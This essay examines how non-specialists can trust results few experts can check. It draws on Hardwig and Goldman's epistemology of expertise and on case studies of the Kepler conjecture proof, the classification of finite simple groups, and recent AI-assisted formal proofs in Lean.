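# Trusting AI results that only a few specialists can check

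## How anyone comes to trust a result they cannot check

Some results in science and mathematics are so specialized that only a handful of people can judge them. There may be only five living people who could find a mistake in a proof from a narrow branch of mathematics, and everyone else, including most other mathematicians, has to decide whether to believe them. The problem is old, but artificial intelligence has made it more common. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, found with help from the company's AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same problem arises when a company announces that its newest AI system is safe enough to release,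 because few outsiders have both the skill and the access to test the claim.

People who cannot check a result can still ask who checked it, who chose and paid the checkers, whether the checkers worked independently of one another, and whether an outsider could repeat their work. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how well someone without the training can judge from the answers whether to trust the result.

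### Believing on someone else's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the problem its modern form in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He began with things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and he doubted he had the ability to do it for some. He believed relativity physics was correct, for example, but could not read the books that supported it.

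In such cases, person B has good reasons to think that person A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are that A has the right training and has done the necessary work, which is not evidence for the claim itself. Learning this about A does not strengthen the case for the claim, and a chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig nonetheless considered B's belief rational. Otherwise, he thought, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, which he found absurd.

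Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data about 50 more. The team then examined more than two million photographs to find and measure 47 events of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper. In Hardwig's view, either the group knows the result and no single member does, or each member knows it "vicariously", without having the evidence.

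In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig took the second course. Knowledge of this kind rests on the competence and honesty of other people, and Hardwig doubted that institutions do much to enforce honesty. Miller and Freiman report in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* that he argued sanctions for scientific fraud are often absent or ineffective, so fear of punishment cannot explain why researchers are trustworthy. Other philosophers have replied that people usually have enough evidence of their own, because they hear the same report from several sources and know something about their informants. Miller and Freiman describe a counter-argument in which two scientists each rely on a colleague and have exactly the same evidence that the colleague is trustworthy, but one colleague's data are sound and the other's are defective. Only the scientist who receives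 the sound data learns anything, and neither scientist can tell which of the two they are.

Hardwig accepted that a layperson can have grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have an interest in the outcome, be lying or hiding a mistake, or be covering for colleagues. Hardwig noted that these suspicions carry much more weight coming from a layperson than from a fellow expert, who can test the argument whatever the motives behind it. So it seems that the fewer people can test an argument, the more everyone else depends on the motives of those few. Hardwig had little to offer when experts disagree. A layperson who could not rank them would have to suspend belief or choose on a non-rational basis.

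### Choosing between rival experts

Alvin Goldman thought this too pessimistic. In *Experts* (2001), he asked whether novices can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another while remaining novices. He listed five kinds of evidence they might use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

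An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, because they consist largely of what Goldman called esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. A novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign of who knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that it is mostly a sign of who has prepared for debates, and that we should expect a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who lacks that skill. Goldman had already conceded part of this, calling quickness and polish problematic indicators.

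Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. When a university awards a doctorate, it certifies that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts that established members of the field regard as basic. A credential is therefore about as reliable as the judgement of the people who award it.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not by itself prove that funding biased anyone's judgement, since companies may have paid to study the drugs they already had most reason to believe in. But a reader who knows nothing about oncology can see who paid and allow for it. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to see from outside,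 and Goldman considered it the more serious problem. Researchers competing for funds may all overstate their evidence, in which case asking a second researcher does not help.

Goldman put most hope in track records. He argued that a novice who cannot judge an expert's answers today may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a statement can be beyond novices at one time and plain to them at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and check. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have a way of knowing that others lack. Novices can then extend their trust to the people this expert trains or recommends.

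Most mathematical theorems never reach a point where a layperson can see that they are true. Some claims are easier to check. If a program finds two large factors of a very large number, for example, anyone with a computer can multiply them together. Mathematicians do have track records of correct and incorrect proofs, but other mathematicians compile them. For most theorems, then, a novice has to rely mainly on whether experts agree and what interests might bias them.

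### What a second opinion is worth

Agreement among specialists is persuasive only to the extent that they are independent, meaning that one specialist's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Suppose half of 1,000 claimed results are right, and each specialist passes every right result but misses the error in a wrong one 30% of the time. One specialist would then pass about 150 wrong results. A second specialist would catch all but about 45 of those if the two were independent, but none of them if both made the same mistakes.

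Suppose a specialist reviews 500 right results and 500 wrong ones, approving all the right ones and missing the errors in 30% of the wrong ones. The specialist then approves 650 results, of which 500 are right, so an approved result has about a 77% chance of being right. If three specialists must approve each result, and each has a 30% chance of missing an error regardless of what the others miss, a wrong result gets past all three 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Only 13 or 14 of the 500 wrong results survive, and the chance that an approved result is right rises to about 97%. But if the three trained in the same place, learned the same techniques and overlook exactly the same errors, the 150 wrong results that get past the first specialist also get past the other two, and the chance stays at about 77%.

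| Who approved the result | Right results approved, of 500 | Wrong results approved, of 500 | Chance that an approved result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 500 | 150 | 77% |
| Three independent specialists | 500 | about 14 | 97% |
| Three specialists with one shared blind spot | 500 | 150 | 77% |

A hundred specialists with that blind spot would also leave the figure at 77%. In real cases, specialists' blind spots presumably overlap only in part, but even a small overlap limits how much more approvals can help. If a tenth of the wrong results contain an error that nobody in the field would notice, those 50 will always get through, and no number of approvals can raise the chance above 91%.

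Goldman gave the general rule, using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose expert X has endorsed a claim and expert Y now endorses it too. What Y adds depends on this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is false)

Each new approval multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this factor. For the independent specialists, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. For the specialists with the shared blind spot, it is 1, so each new approval leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true even if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is 40% whether X is right or wrong.

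Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement with a first carries weight when the second would have had some chance of catching the first's mistake. The second expert may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may have studied the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first never considered, and found answers to them. Most proof checking is of this second kind. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen observe in *The role of testimony in mathematics* that many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they build on it without checking it themselves. The paper defends this habit, arguing that different experts check in different ways.

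Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's rule, arguing that dependent opinions sometimes add something and that Goldman's formal argument needs an unjustified assumption. The calculation above does not rely on the rule, because it stipulates that the three specialists miss the same errors, which may or may not be true of real specialists.

That question may be the hardest one for an outsider. Levy points out that researchers constantly depend on one another, and for good reasons. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and drops lines of research that colleagues have abandoned. Telling healthy reliance from herding requires knowing how the particular field works, which a novice doesn't. Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but that the criteria are little help to people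 who don't know whom to trust or who trust the wrong people to begin with. This seems largely right about blind spots in technique, but some of the relevant facts are easier to find. An outsider can often learn whether three reviewers work for the same company, whether they saw each other's verdicts before giving their own, and whether they all relied on the same software.

### What it means to verify a proof

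A proof is an argument that leads from definitions and accepted results to a theorem, by steps that each follow from what came before. In *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, Andersen (2021) argues that mathematics is unusually reliable because different experts can go through a proof step by step and the community accepts it only after a number of them have done so. Referees, the specialists whom a journal asks to judge a submitted paper, do part of this checking. They are usually unpaid and anonymous.

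Greiffenhagen's study of how mathematicians check correctness describes a literature full of mistakes, from typing errors to flaws that invalidate the proof. In 1935, one author identified 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Greiffenhagen also repeats an editor's half-joking estimate that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed, but adds that this may be an exaggeration. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) points out that mathematicians often have to decide whether to believe a result without access to its proof, and then they rely on indirect grounds, much as laypeople do.

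A proof assistant replaces part of this human checking. It is a program in which people or AI systems write a proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. The one most mathematicians use is Lean. A small core of the program, called the kernel, checks each proof and accepts or rejects it. Keeping the kernel small limits how much code a user has to trust, since a fault elsewhere in the program should not make the kernel accept a bad proof. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the program's language, together with all the definitions it uses.

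"The proof has been verified" can mean several things. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, complain that the phrase combines different questions. It helps to keep three of them separate when deciding what to believe.

A proof assistant's kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Kallel and El Louadi call this check the strongest guarantee that mathematics has. Running the proof through a second, separately written checker strengthens the guarantee further, because two programs by different authors are less likely to contain the same bug.

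A proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, in Lean with a careless definition that counts every odd number as prime. The statement is then true and very easy to prove, since every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. The kernel would accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. In the terms of the earlier calculation, this is a blind spot that all proof checkers share. Approval from ten of them would give no evidence that the statement is faithful, because each checks the proof against the statement it receives. Finding the fault takes a person who knows both the mathematics and the formal language, and Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could take over that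 final judgement. In an advanced subject there may be very few such people.

A third question is whether anyone understands why the theorem is true, whereas Kallel and El Louadi's third question is whether the result is new and whether it matters. Understanding is a large part of what mathematicians want from a proof, and a correct proof may not supply it. *Proof in the time of machines* (2023) anticipates that mathematicians may come to use proof checkers as "black boxes", believing the verdict without knowing how the machine reached it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value for knowledge. An outsider who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can do without the understanding, provided that someone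 competent has read the formal statement.

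## The Kepler conjecture: referees who could not finish

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. No mathematician could check their proof of this, the four colour theorem, by hand. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and a computer then ruled out each one. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal *Annals of Mathematics*, said that some mathematicians thought using a computer was cheating (Thomas, 2004, *Welcome to the maths lab*). Haken told a congress in 1978 that the computer could also print the full proof, on perhaps 30,000 pages, and asked who wanted to see it (Gamburd, 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*).

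The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the proof of the four-color theorem in 1979 because he thought a proof must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it themselves. Nobody had gone through the computer's cases, so anyone who believed the theorem was relying partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, much as a chemist relies on an instrument. Fukui (2026) explains in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that, in Tymoczko's view, accepting the theorem let an empirical element into mathematics. Gamburd notes that people devised the strategy and left only tedious work to the machine. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the proof gives no understanding, but a tedious calculation can still contain a mistake.

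Other mathematicians found a simpler computer proof of the four colour theorem in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof in the proof assistant Coq. People who accepted the theorem could now rely on Coq's general-purpose kernel instead of programs written for this one problem. The proof was no more surveyable than before, since nobody had read all the cases.

### Hales's proof

The *Annals* faced a harder version of the same problem with the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement, called the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Editors had reason to be careful with claimed proofs. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, announced one, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to it. In *The Formal Proof of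 the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the dispute made the field "toxic" for a few years.

Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. They cut space into cells fitted to the packing, which turned a claim about infinitely many balls into a claim about one ball and its near neighbours. They recorded the pattern of neighbours as a graph, a set of dots and lines drawn without crossings. Any counterexample would have to produce a graph with a long list of properties, and a computer listed all the graphs that had them, about 5,000 in the original version. For each graph, the computer then tried to show that no real balls could sit in that pattern because the constraints on their distances and angles contradict one another.

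The argument also needed many inequalities, usually in six variables or fewer. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which tracks a range certain to contain the true value. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, give the example of showing that x − arctan(x) is positive for every x between 1 and 2. The simplest interval calculation gives a range from −0.11 to 1.22, which does not prove this because it includes negative numbers. A more careful calculation gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927, which does. When the careful method also fails, the computer cuts the region into smaller pieces and tries again on each.

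Hales and Ferguson wrote separate programs for this, in different programming languages, and compared them to find bugs. The code therefore had a partly independent check before any referee saw the proof, though both programs used the same algorithms.

### Twelve referees and a 99% verdict

The *Annals* invited Hales to submit the proof, and the editors appointed twelve referees, though most journals use one to three. The panel began work in 1999 under Gábor Fejes Tóth, a mathematician in Budapest. His father, László, had devised the first detailed strategy for proving the conjecture in 1953 and was the first to suggest using computers, which suggests the editors had few people to ask.

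The referees could not read all the code and its output. They ran consistency checks, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic of the programs, meeting in seminars that lasted whole academic years. After four years Fejes Tóth reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct, but that the panel could not certify it. "We failed," MacPherson said at the meeting Thomas attended. He added that everything the referees had looked at was just as Hales said, but there was too much to look at. MacPherson had also told Hales that a clearer manuscript might have helped. He had asked for a rewrite, but the two authors had not wanted to spend another year on one.

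The 99% was an expert's degree of confidence, and nobody had measured how often proofs of this kind turn out to be wrong. MacPherson repeated a comparison between Hales's proof and a telephone directory. Spot checks can show that a directory is mostly accurate, but they can easily miss one wrong number, and one wrong entry in this proof might have let a counterexample through. The referees had also worked together, so their agreement was probably worth less than twelve independent verdicts.

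The *Annals* published an abridged version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full version a year later, according to the preface to Hales and Ferguson (2011), *The Kepler Conjecture*. The editors of the *Annals* had planned to add a note saying that parts of the paper could not be checked. Accounts differ on whether they did. An article in *Science* describes the paper as appearing with a disclaimer, and Fukui also writes that it carried the referees' caveat. But Techdirt's *Do You Trust Computer Mathematicians?* (2004) describes a compromise in which the written argument and the computer part would go to different journals, because nobody wanted to imply that a possibly very good proof was less valid. Hales mentions only a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, which the editors issued when the paper came out.

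That policy is still on the *Annals of Mathematics*' *Editorial Board* page. The journal will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part for correctness as usual. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine what the authors did to prevent errors, such as using interval arithmetic to control rounding errors, repeating calculations, and writing code that an interested person can readily check. The editors call such code "surveyable", by which they mean something much weaker than Tymoczko did. The authors must also supply the code and its output, which the journal keeps on its website.

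Under this rule, referees judge the authors' precautions and leave the calculations to anyone willing to repeat them. Thomas compares this to the way journals treat experiments, where the final test is whether other people get the same result. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) put more weight on that later checking and state that independent researchers should be able to examine all the relevant calculations. This access is only useful if somebody does the checking, which is hard enough that twelve specialists had just spent four years on the Kepler proof without being able to finish.

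### How Flyspeck replaced the referees

Hales announced his response in January 2003, before the paper had appeared. He would write the entire proof in a proof assistant, so that nobody would need to take the referees' word for it. He called the project Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler", and has since said that he began it out of frustration and to bypass the referees. He guessed that it would need 20 person-years. It finished in August 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, with about 500,000 lines of code. (AI has since made this kind of work far faster. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a project that produced 13 million lines in 11 days.)

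Most of the work used HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of a few hundred lines. The kernel allows ten basic rules of inference and three axioms, and every theorem must be derived from these. Even each addition or multiplication in the inequalities had to be proved as a small theorem. Hales's ordinary program could check the inequalities in about 10 hours, while the formal version took about 5,000 processor-hours.

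| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Size of the task | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | HOL Light | about 300 pages of text | about 5 hours |
| Contradictory constraints | HOL Light | 43,078 linear programs | about 15 hours |
| List of possible graphs | Isabelle | 2 billion graphs searched, 18,762 kept | a few hours |
| Inequalities | HOL Light | more than 23,000, after subdivision | about 5,000 processor-hours |

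Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi shared the work, with support from the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft's cloud research programme and several universities and institutes. Hales was checking his own theorem, which would be a problem in ordinary refereeing but matters less here because the kernel applies the same rules to every lemma, whoever wrote it. For the same reason, the project could accept proofs from people it had no particular reason to trust.

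Josef Urban and an anonymous referee each reran the whole verification. Mark Adams replayed the main part in HOL Zero, a related but separate program. Urban and Adams were co-authors of the project's official paper, so the referee was presumably the only outsider of the three. An outsider can now repeat the check without an invitation, because the files are free, and Hales and colleagues encourage readers to run the main part on their own computers. Repeating the work that left the original referees 99% certain would have meant finding another dozen specialists with years to spare.

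Flyspeck settled that the theorem was true, but it did not verify the proof the referees had read. Hales kept rewriting the argument as he formalised it, and after 2007 he adopted a better way of dividing up space, invented by Christian Marchal. The final inequalities are completely different from those in the 1998 proof, so Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original text or its code.

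The formalisation project corrected hundreds of small errors in the original proof and one significant error in the main estimate, the hardest part of the written argument. This most serious known error was in the human part, which the journal regarded as successfully checked, although most of the worry had been about the computer. Hales and five co-authors published a repair in 2010. The project also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. The faulty code happened never to run in the 1998 proof, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

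I would not conclude that the referees did a bad job.

Their conclusion was right, and the repair did not change the proof's strategy. Finding the gap required a method that checks every step, however plausible it looks.

### What the computer check left open

HOL Light's verdict applies to the formal statement, and someone still has to read that. Hales's team kept it short. It treats a packing V as the set of centres of balls of radius 1, so that any two centres are at least 2 apart, and it runs:

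For every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is at most πr³/√18 + cr².

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of balls by r³ gives roughly the share of the container they fill. The bound on that share is π/√18 + c/r. The term c/r allows for the edge of the container and approaches zero as the container grows, which leaves Kepler's 74%.

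In *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, Scharf (2017) draws attention to the order of two phrases in this statement. "For every packing there is a constant" allows a different constant for each packing. A mathematician may want the stronger claim that one constant works for all packings, but "There is a constant for every packing" would be ambiguous in English.

The stronger claim matters for finite containers. For a pile of 500 balls, setting c to 500 makes the formal statement true however the balls lie, so the statement gives no useful limit on how tightly anyone can pack them. With one constant for all packings, the bound would have to hold for every pile in every container. Scharf calculated such a constant, 24,373, from the written proof. The resulting bound is very loose, since it limits density to below 100% only when the container's radius is more than about 94,000 times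 that of a ball.

Hales and colleagues had already written that a single constant exists and that they had formalised only the weaker version. That version is enough for Kepler's conjecture, which concerns density as the container grows without limit, so Flyspeck's formal statement is faithful to the conjecture. But someone who heard that a computer had verified the conjecture, and wanted to use it for balls in a box, could easily assume that the verification covered the stronger version. The evidence for the stronger version includes Scharf's calculation, which Hales describes as informal.

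The 2024 retrospective describes a more worrying problem, inside the proof. The project proved in Isabelle that its list of graphs was complete, and did everything else in HOL Light. Hales translated the statement of the Isabelle result into HOL Light's language by hand, and the HOL Light proof assumes the translated statement. He calls this the "weakest link" in the project. If the two versions differed in some detail, each proof assistant could correctly accept its own part without the two parts together proving the conjecture. Running either program again would not reveal the mismatch. The translation involves little mathematics, but the definitions are awkward. The Isabelle proof defines a planar graph as whatever a certain algorithm generates, and Hales designed that algorithm around 1993 without formal proof in mind.

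Hales and colleagues therefore say that a human auditor should run the proof, read the definitions behind the final theorem, look for extra axioms, and compare the two versions of the graph result. Adams advises auditors to assume malicious intent, since someone under pressure to finish could exploit a flaw in the software. Only a small part of the audit needs specialised mathematics, and any trained user of the two proof assistants could do the rest. That group is much larger than the one that could have refereed the 1998 proof, though still small.

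### Does confidence come from readers?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process rather than through formal derivations. In their account, people gain confidence in a proof by reading it, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it in other work. They concluded that formal verification could never play the role for computer programs that proofs play in mathematics.

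The review at the *Annals* fits De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's account well. The proof was too long for people to read properly, the social process stalled, and the referees' confidence stayed at 99%. Flyspeck fits the account less well, because it gave mathematicians a reason to believe the theorem without anyone having to read half a million lines of code, and it found a gap that the social process had missed. Zeilberger (2010), in *Opinion 112*, points out that the *Annals* took years over Hales's paper but only a couple of months to accept a computer-free proof by Daniel Biss that turned out to be seriously flawed. A defender of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis can answer that readers did catch the flaw in the end, since another mathematician, Nikolai Mnev, found it. This seems right, but anyone who used the paper in the meantime was still relying on a flawed proof.

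The social process also contributed more to Flyspeck than the kernel's acceptance of the proof would suggest. Marchal's new way of dividing space made the written argument much shorter. Hales used one of the proof's central inequalities to settle two other open problems about packings. While reading the argument closely for another purpose, Scharf noticed that one step holds only under a condition, which the proof happens to satisfy. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the underlying plan was robust, and Hales's proof seems to be one of these. Even trust in HOL Light depends partly on the many people who have examined its kernel.

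Fukui judges that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about where the social process would end up. In this case, much of it moved to checking the definitions and the connections between programs, which has been slow. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced a second translation of the graph result, partly by machine, which could help remove the weakest link. Hales wrote in his retrospective that someone still needed to check whether it agreed with his own translation.

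## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof known to few specialists

The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof could not finish checking it because so much of it was computer output. Mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups in ordinary journal articles, but Fukui notes that no referee read all of it either.

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row gives another member, and every member can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Many groups divide into smaller ones, much as whole numbers divide into factors, and the simple groups, like the primes, cannot be divided further. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the AI company Axiom's announcement of its own formal proof, the list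 has 18 infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that fit none of them. Sixteen of the families are "groups of Lie type", built from finite number systems. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

Mathematicians use the list to prove things about finite groups in general, and *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions applications in number theory, geometry and combinatorics. Peiran Wu, who started the Lean users' discussion *The state of finite simple groups* (2024), points out that many results that depend on the theorem involve checking the sporadic groups one by one. If there were an undiscovered sporadic group, all of those arguments would have missed a case.

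### Five hundred articles and no editor

About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles. Nobody was in charge, though Daniel Gorenstein came closest, and he proposed a 16-step plan in 1971. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023) describes how the work went, drawing on research by Alma Steingart. In 1980 Gorenstein estimated that the proof was 5,000 to 10,000 pages long. By 1994 he and two colleagues had put it at 10,000 to 15,000, so even the person who knew the proof best was unsure of its length.

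Some specialists admitted that they could not follow one another's papers. Paul Fong reviewed a 260-page article co-written by his former teacher, Richard Brauer, and wrote in *Mathematical Reviews* that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, who was well known in the field for making mistakes. When an interviewer asked Gorenstein about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Steingart concludes that group theorists accepted such papers partly because of their authors' reputations.

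Group theorists called most of these mistakes "local errors", meaning ones that a specialist could repair with known methods. Walter Feit wrote in 1983 that most experts expected no error to change the final list. They had less reason to be confident of noticing a missing group. Ronald Solomon recalled a colleague asking John Thompson, a leading figure in the project, whether he would ever find the one group everybody had missed if he could not enter heaven until he did. Thompson answered, "Absolutely not."

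### The quasithin gap

In a book published in 1982, Gorenstein wrote that the proof had been complete since February 1981. An earlier draft gave the date as August 1980. Many of the results were still unpublished preprints. Fukui dates the announcement to 1983. On all of these dates, the proof still lacked a large case, the quasithin groups, which roughly resemble the smaller groups of Lie type. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004, in a work of more than 1,200 pages. Koichiro Harada and Solomon later filled in another omitted case.

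When Gorenstein made his announcement, specialists knew that the quasithin groups had to be classified. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell explain that they were relying on a faulty sketch of a proof. Anyone who asked to see the finished proof would have found the gap, but the people best placed to ask seem to have assumed that someone had it.

Outsiders had much less information. In December 1985, Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* described a 15,000-page proof to general readers, 19 years before Aschbacher and Smith finished the quasithin proof. Mathematicians in other fields could have learned a little more. Fukui reports that Saunders Mac Lane remarked in print in 1994 that part of the classification had not yet been published. An outsider can check whether a proof has been published without understanding it. But outsiders had to know that the plan required a quasithin proof before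 they could ask where it was, and the preprints circulated within a close group that other mathematicians found hard to join.

### Rewriting the proof before its authors retire

By the early 1980s Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had begun a second-generation proof. They wanted to correct the local errors, use later ideas to simplify earlier papers, and show how the parts fit together. The first volume came out in 1994, and they expected the whole proof to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages. Wu wrote in 2024 that the final volumes were nearly complete and that the series would run to about 5,000 pages. In November 2026 Fukui described the series as still unfinished. The new proof also relies on some background results from outside the series, so it does not replace all of the older literature.

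The project exists partly because the specialists are growing old. Gorenstein, who died before the series was published, warned in 1983 that the proof might be "buried within the dusty pages of forgotten journals". Smith said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon have written a 350-page overview, which Scientific American compared to a student's study guide.

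Writing the proof down preserves only part of what the specialists know. Some theorems were so familiar to group theorists in the 1970s that nobody published them, and the new volumes can include these. It is harder to record the skill of spotting a faulty step and knowing which method will repair it. A local error that specialists can easily fix becomes more serious once those specialists are gone.

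### Can a community know what no member has checked?

Hardwig's physicists had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since none of the 99 authors could vouch for the whole paper. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that a community can know a proof the way NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. One employee knows how to write the software, another knows how to make the fuel, and NASA combines what they know. Around 1980 perhaps a dozen people, Gorenstein among them, had a fairly detailed overview of the classification, but none of them understood every part in depth. On this view, each contributor in 2004 understood their own part, and group theorists collectively knew how the parts fitted together. The community therefore knew the proof although no member did, and anyone else could know that the theorem was true by taking the community's word for it.

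This depends on the errors being fixable and on there being no missing groups. Group theorists supported the second assumption by pointing out that so many people were working in the field that somebody would have found another sporadic group by now if there were one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this kind of support "coverage". For example, people know without checking that their country has not gone to war this morning, because they would have heard. The reasoning depends on how good the people looking are, how willing they are to report what they find, and how fast the news travels. Members of the public have to wait for a journalist to write about a discovery that a group theorist would hear about from colleagues.

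Habgood-Coote and Tanswell accept that coverage was not good enough in 1980. Group theorists may have been justified in believing the proof was complete, but they could not have known this, because the proof was incomplete. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell leave open whether coverage is good enough today. A mathematician who found a new simple group would certainly publish it, but one who finds a mistake in an old paper usually just writes to the author. Hearing of no problems is therefore better evidence that the list is complete than that the proof is sound.

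Habgood-Coote and Tanswell themselves raise the objection that "local error" has no clear limits, and that the label makes any mistake sound harmless until someone tries and fails to repair it. They also note that not every mathematician is happy to cite the theorem, and give the example of Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who now leads a project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

### What Axiom found in the old papers

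In the 2024 discussion that Wu started, Buzzard thought people had no hope of formalising the classification because the proof was too long, and he suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. Axiom announced a complete formal proof on 26 October 2026. Its staff had spent 24 days directing dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the first-generation proof.

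Most of the mistakes Axiom found in the published papers were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions. Another 34 were more significant, and the worst concerned a step called the unbalanced group theorem, which classifies the finite groups that are unbalanced (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). For any finite group G, let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements (a normal subgroup is a smaller group by which G can be divided). Let t be an element of G that undoes itself, as a half-turn does, and let C(t) be the group of elements of G that give the same result whether they come before or after t. G is unbalanced if, for some choice of t, O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G).

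Axiom found counterexamples to a claim used in the 1986 proof of this theorem. The theorem is true, but Axiom had to prove it another way. The mistake had been in a key part of the classification for 40 years, while other mathematicians cited the result.

This strengthens the sceptic's reply. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell hold that nobody can know a theorem on the basis of an incorrect proof. If the community's knowledge is the sum of the parts its members know, and one necessary part was wrong, then the community did not know the proof in 2004, unless the mistake counts as fixable. They define a fixable error as one that experts could easily correct without substantial new mathematics, and a new proof of a key theorem seems to stretch that definition. But Feit's prediction held up, since the list of groups did not change. Mathematicians who used the list were right to rely on it, even though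 the published proof had a gap.

Work by separate teams supports part of the formal proof. Nie and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, spent about seven months using AI to formalise several of the classification's early parts. These include the odd order theorem, which Feit and Thompson proved in 1963 and an earlier team formalised in Coq in 2012. Axiom's version seems to be the only formal proof of much of the later argument.

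Axiom has published its code, but rerunning it probably takes a very large computer. To compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic, the company that had produced the proof.

### Who has read the definitions?

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard looked at Axiom's formal statement. The file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions needed to understand the statement, including those of the sporadic groups. As of 12 November, 17 days after the announcement, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that the sporadic groups were defined correctly.

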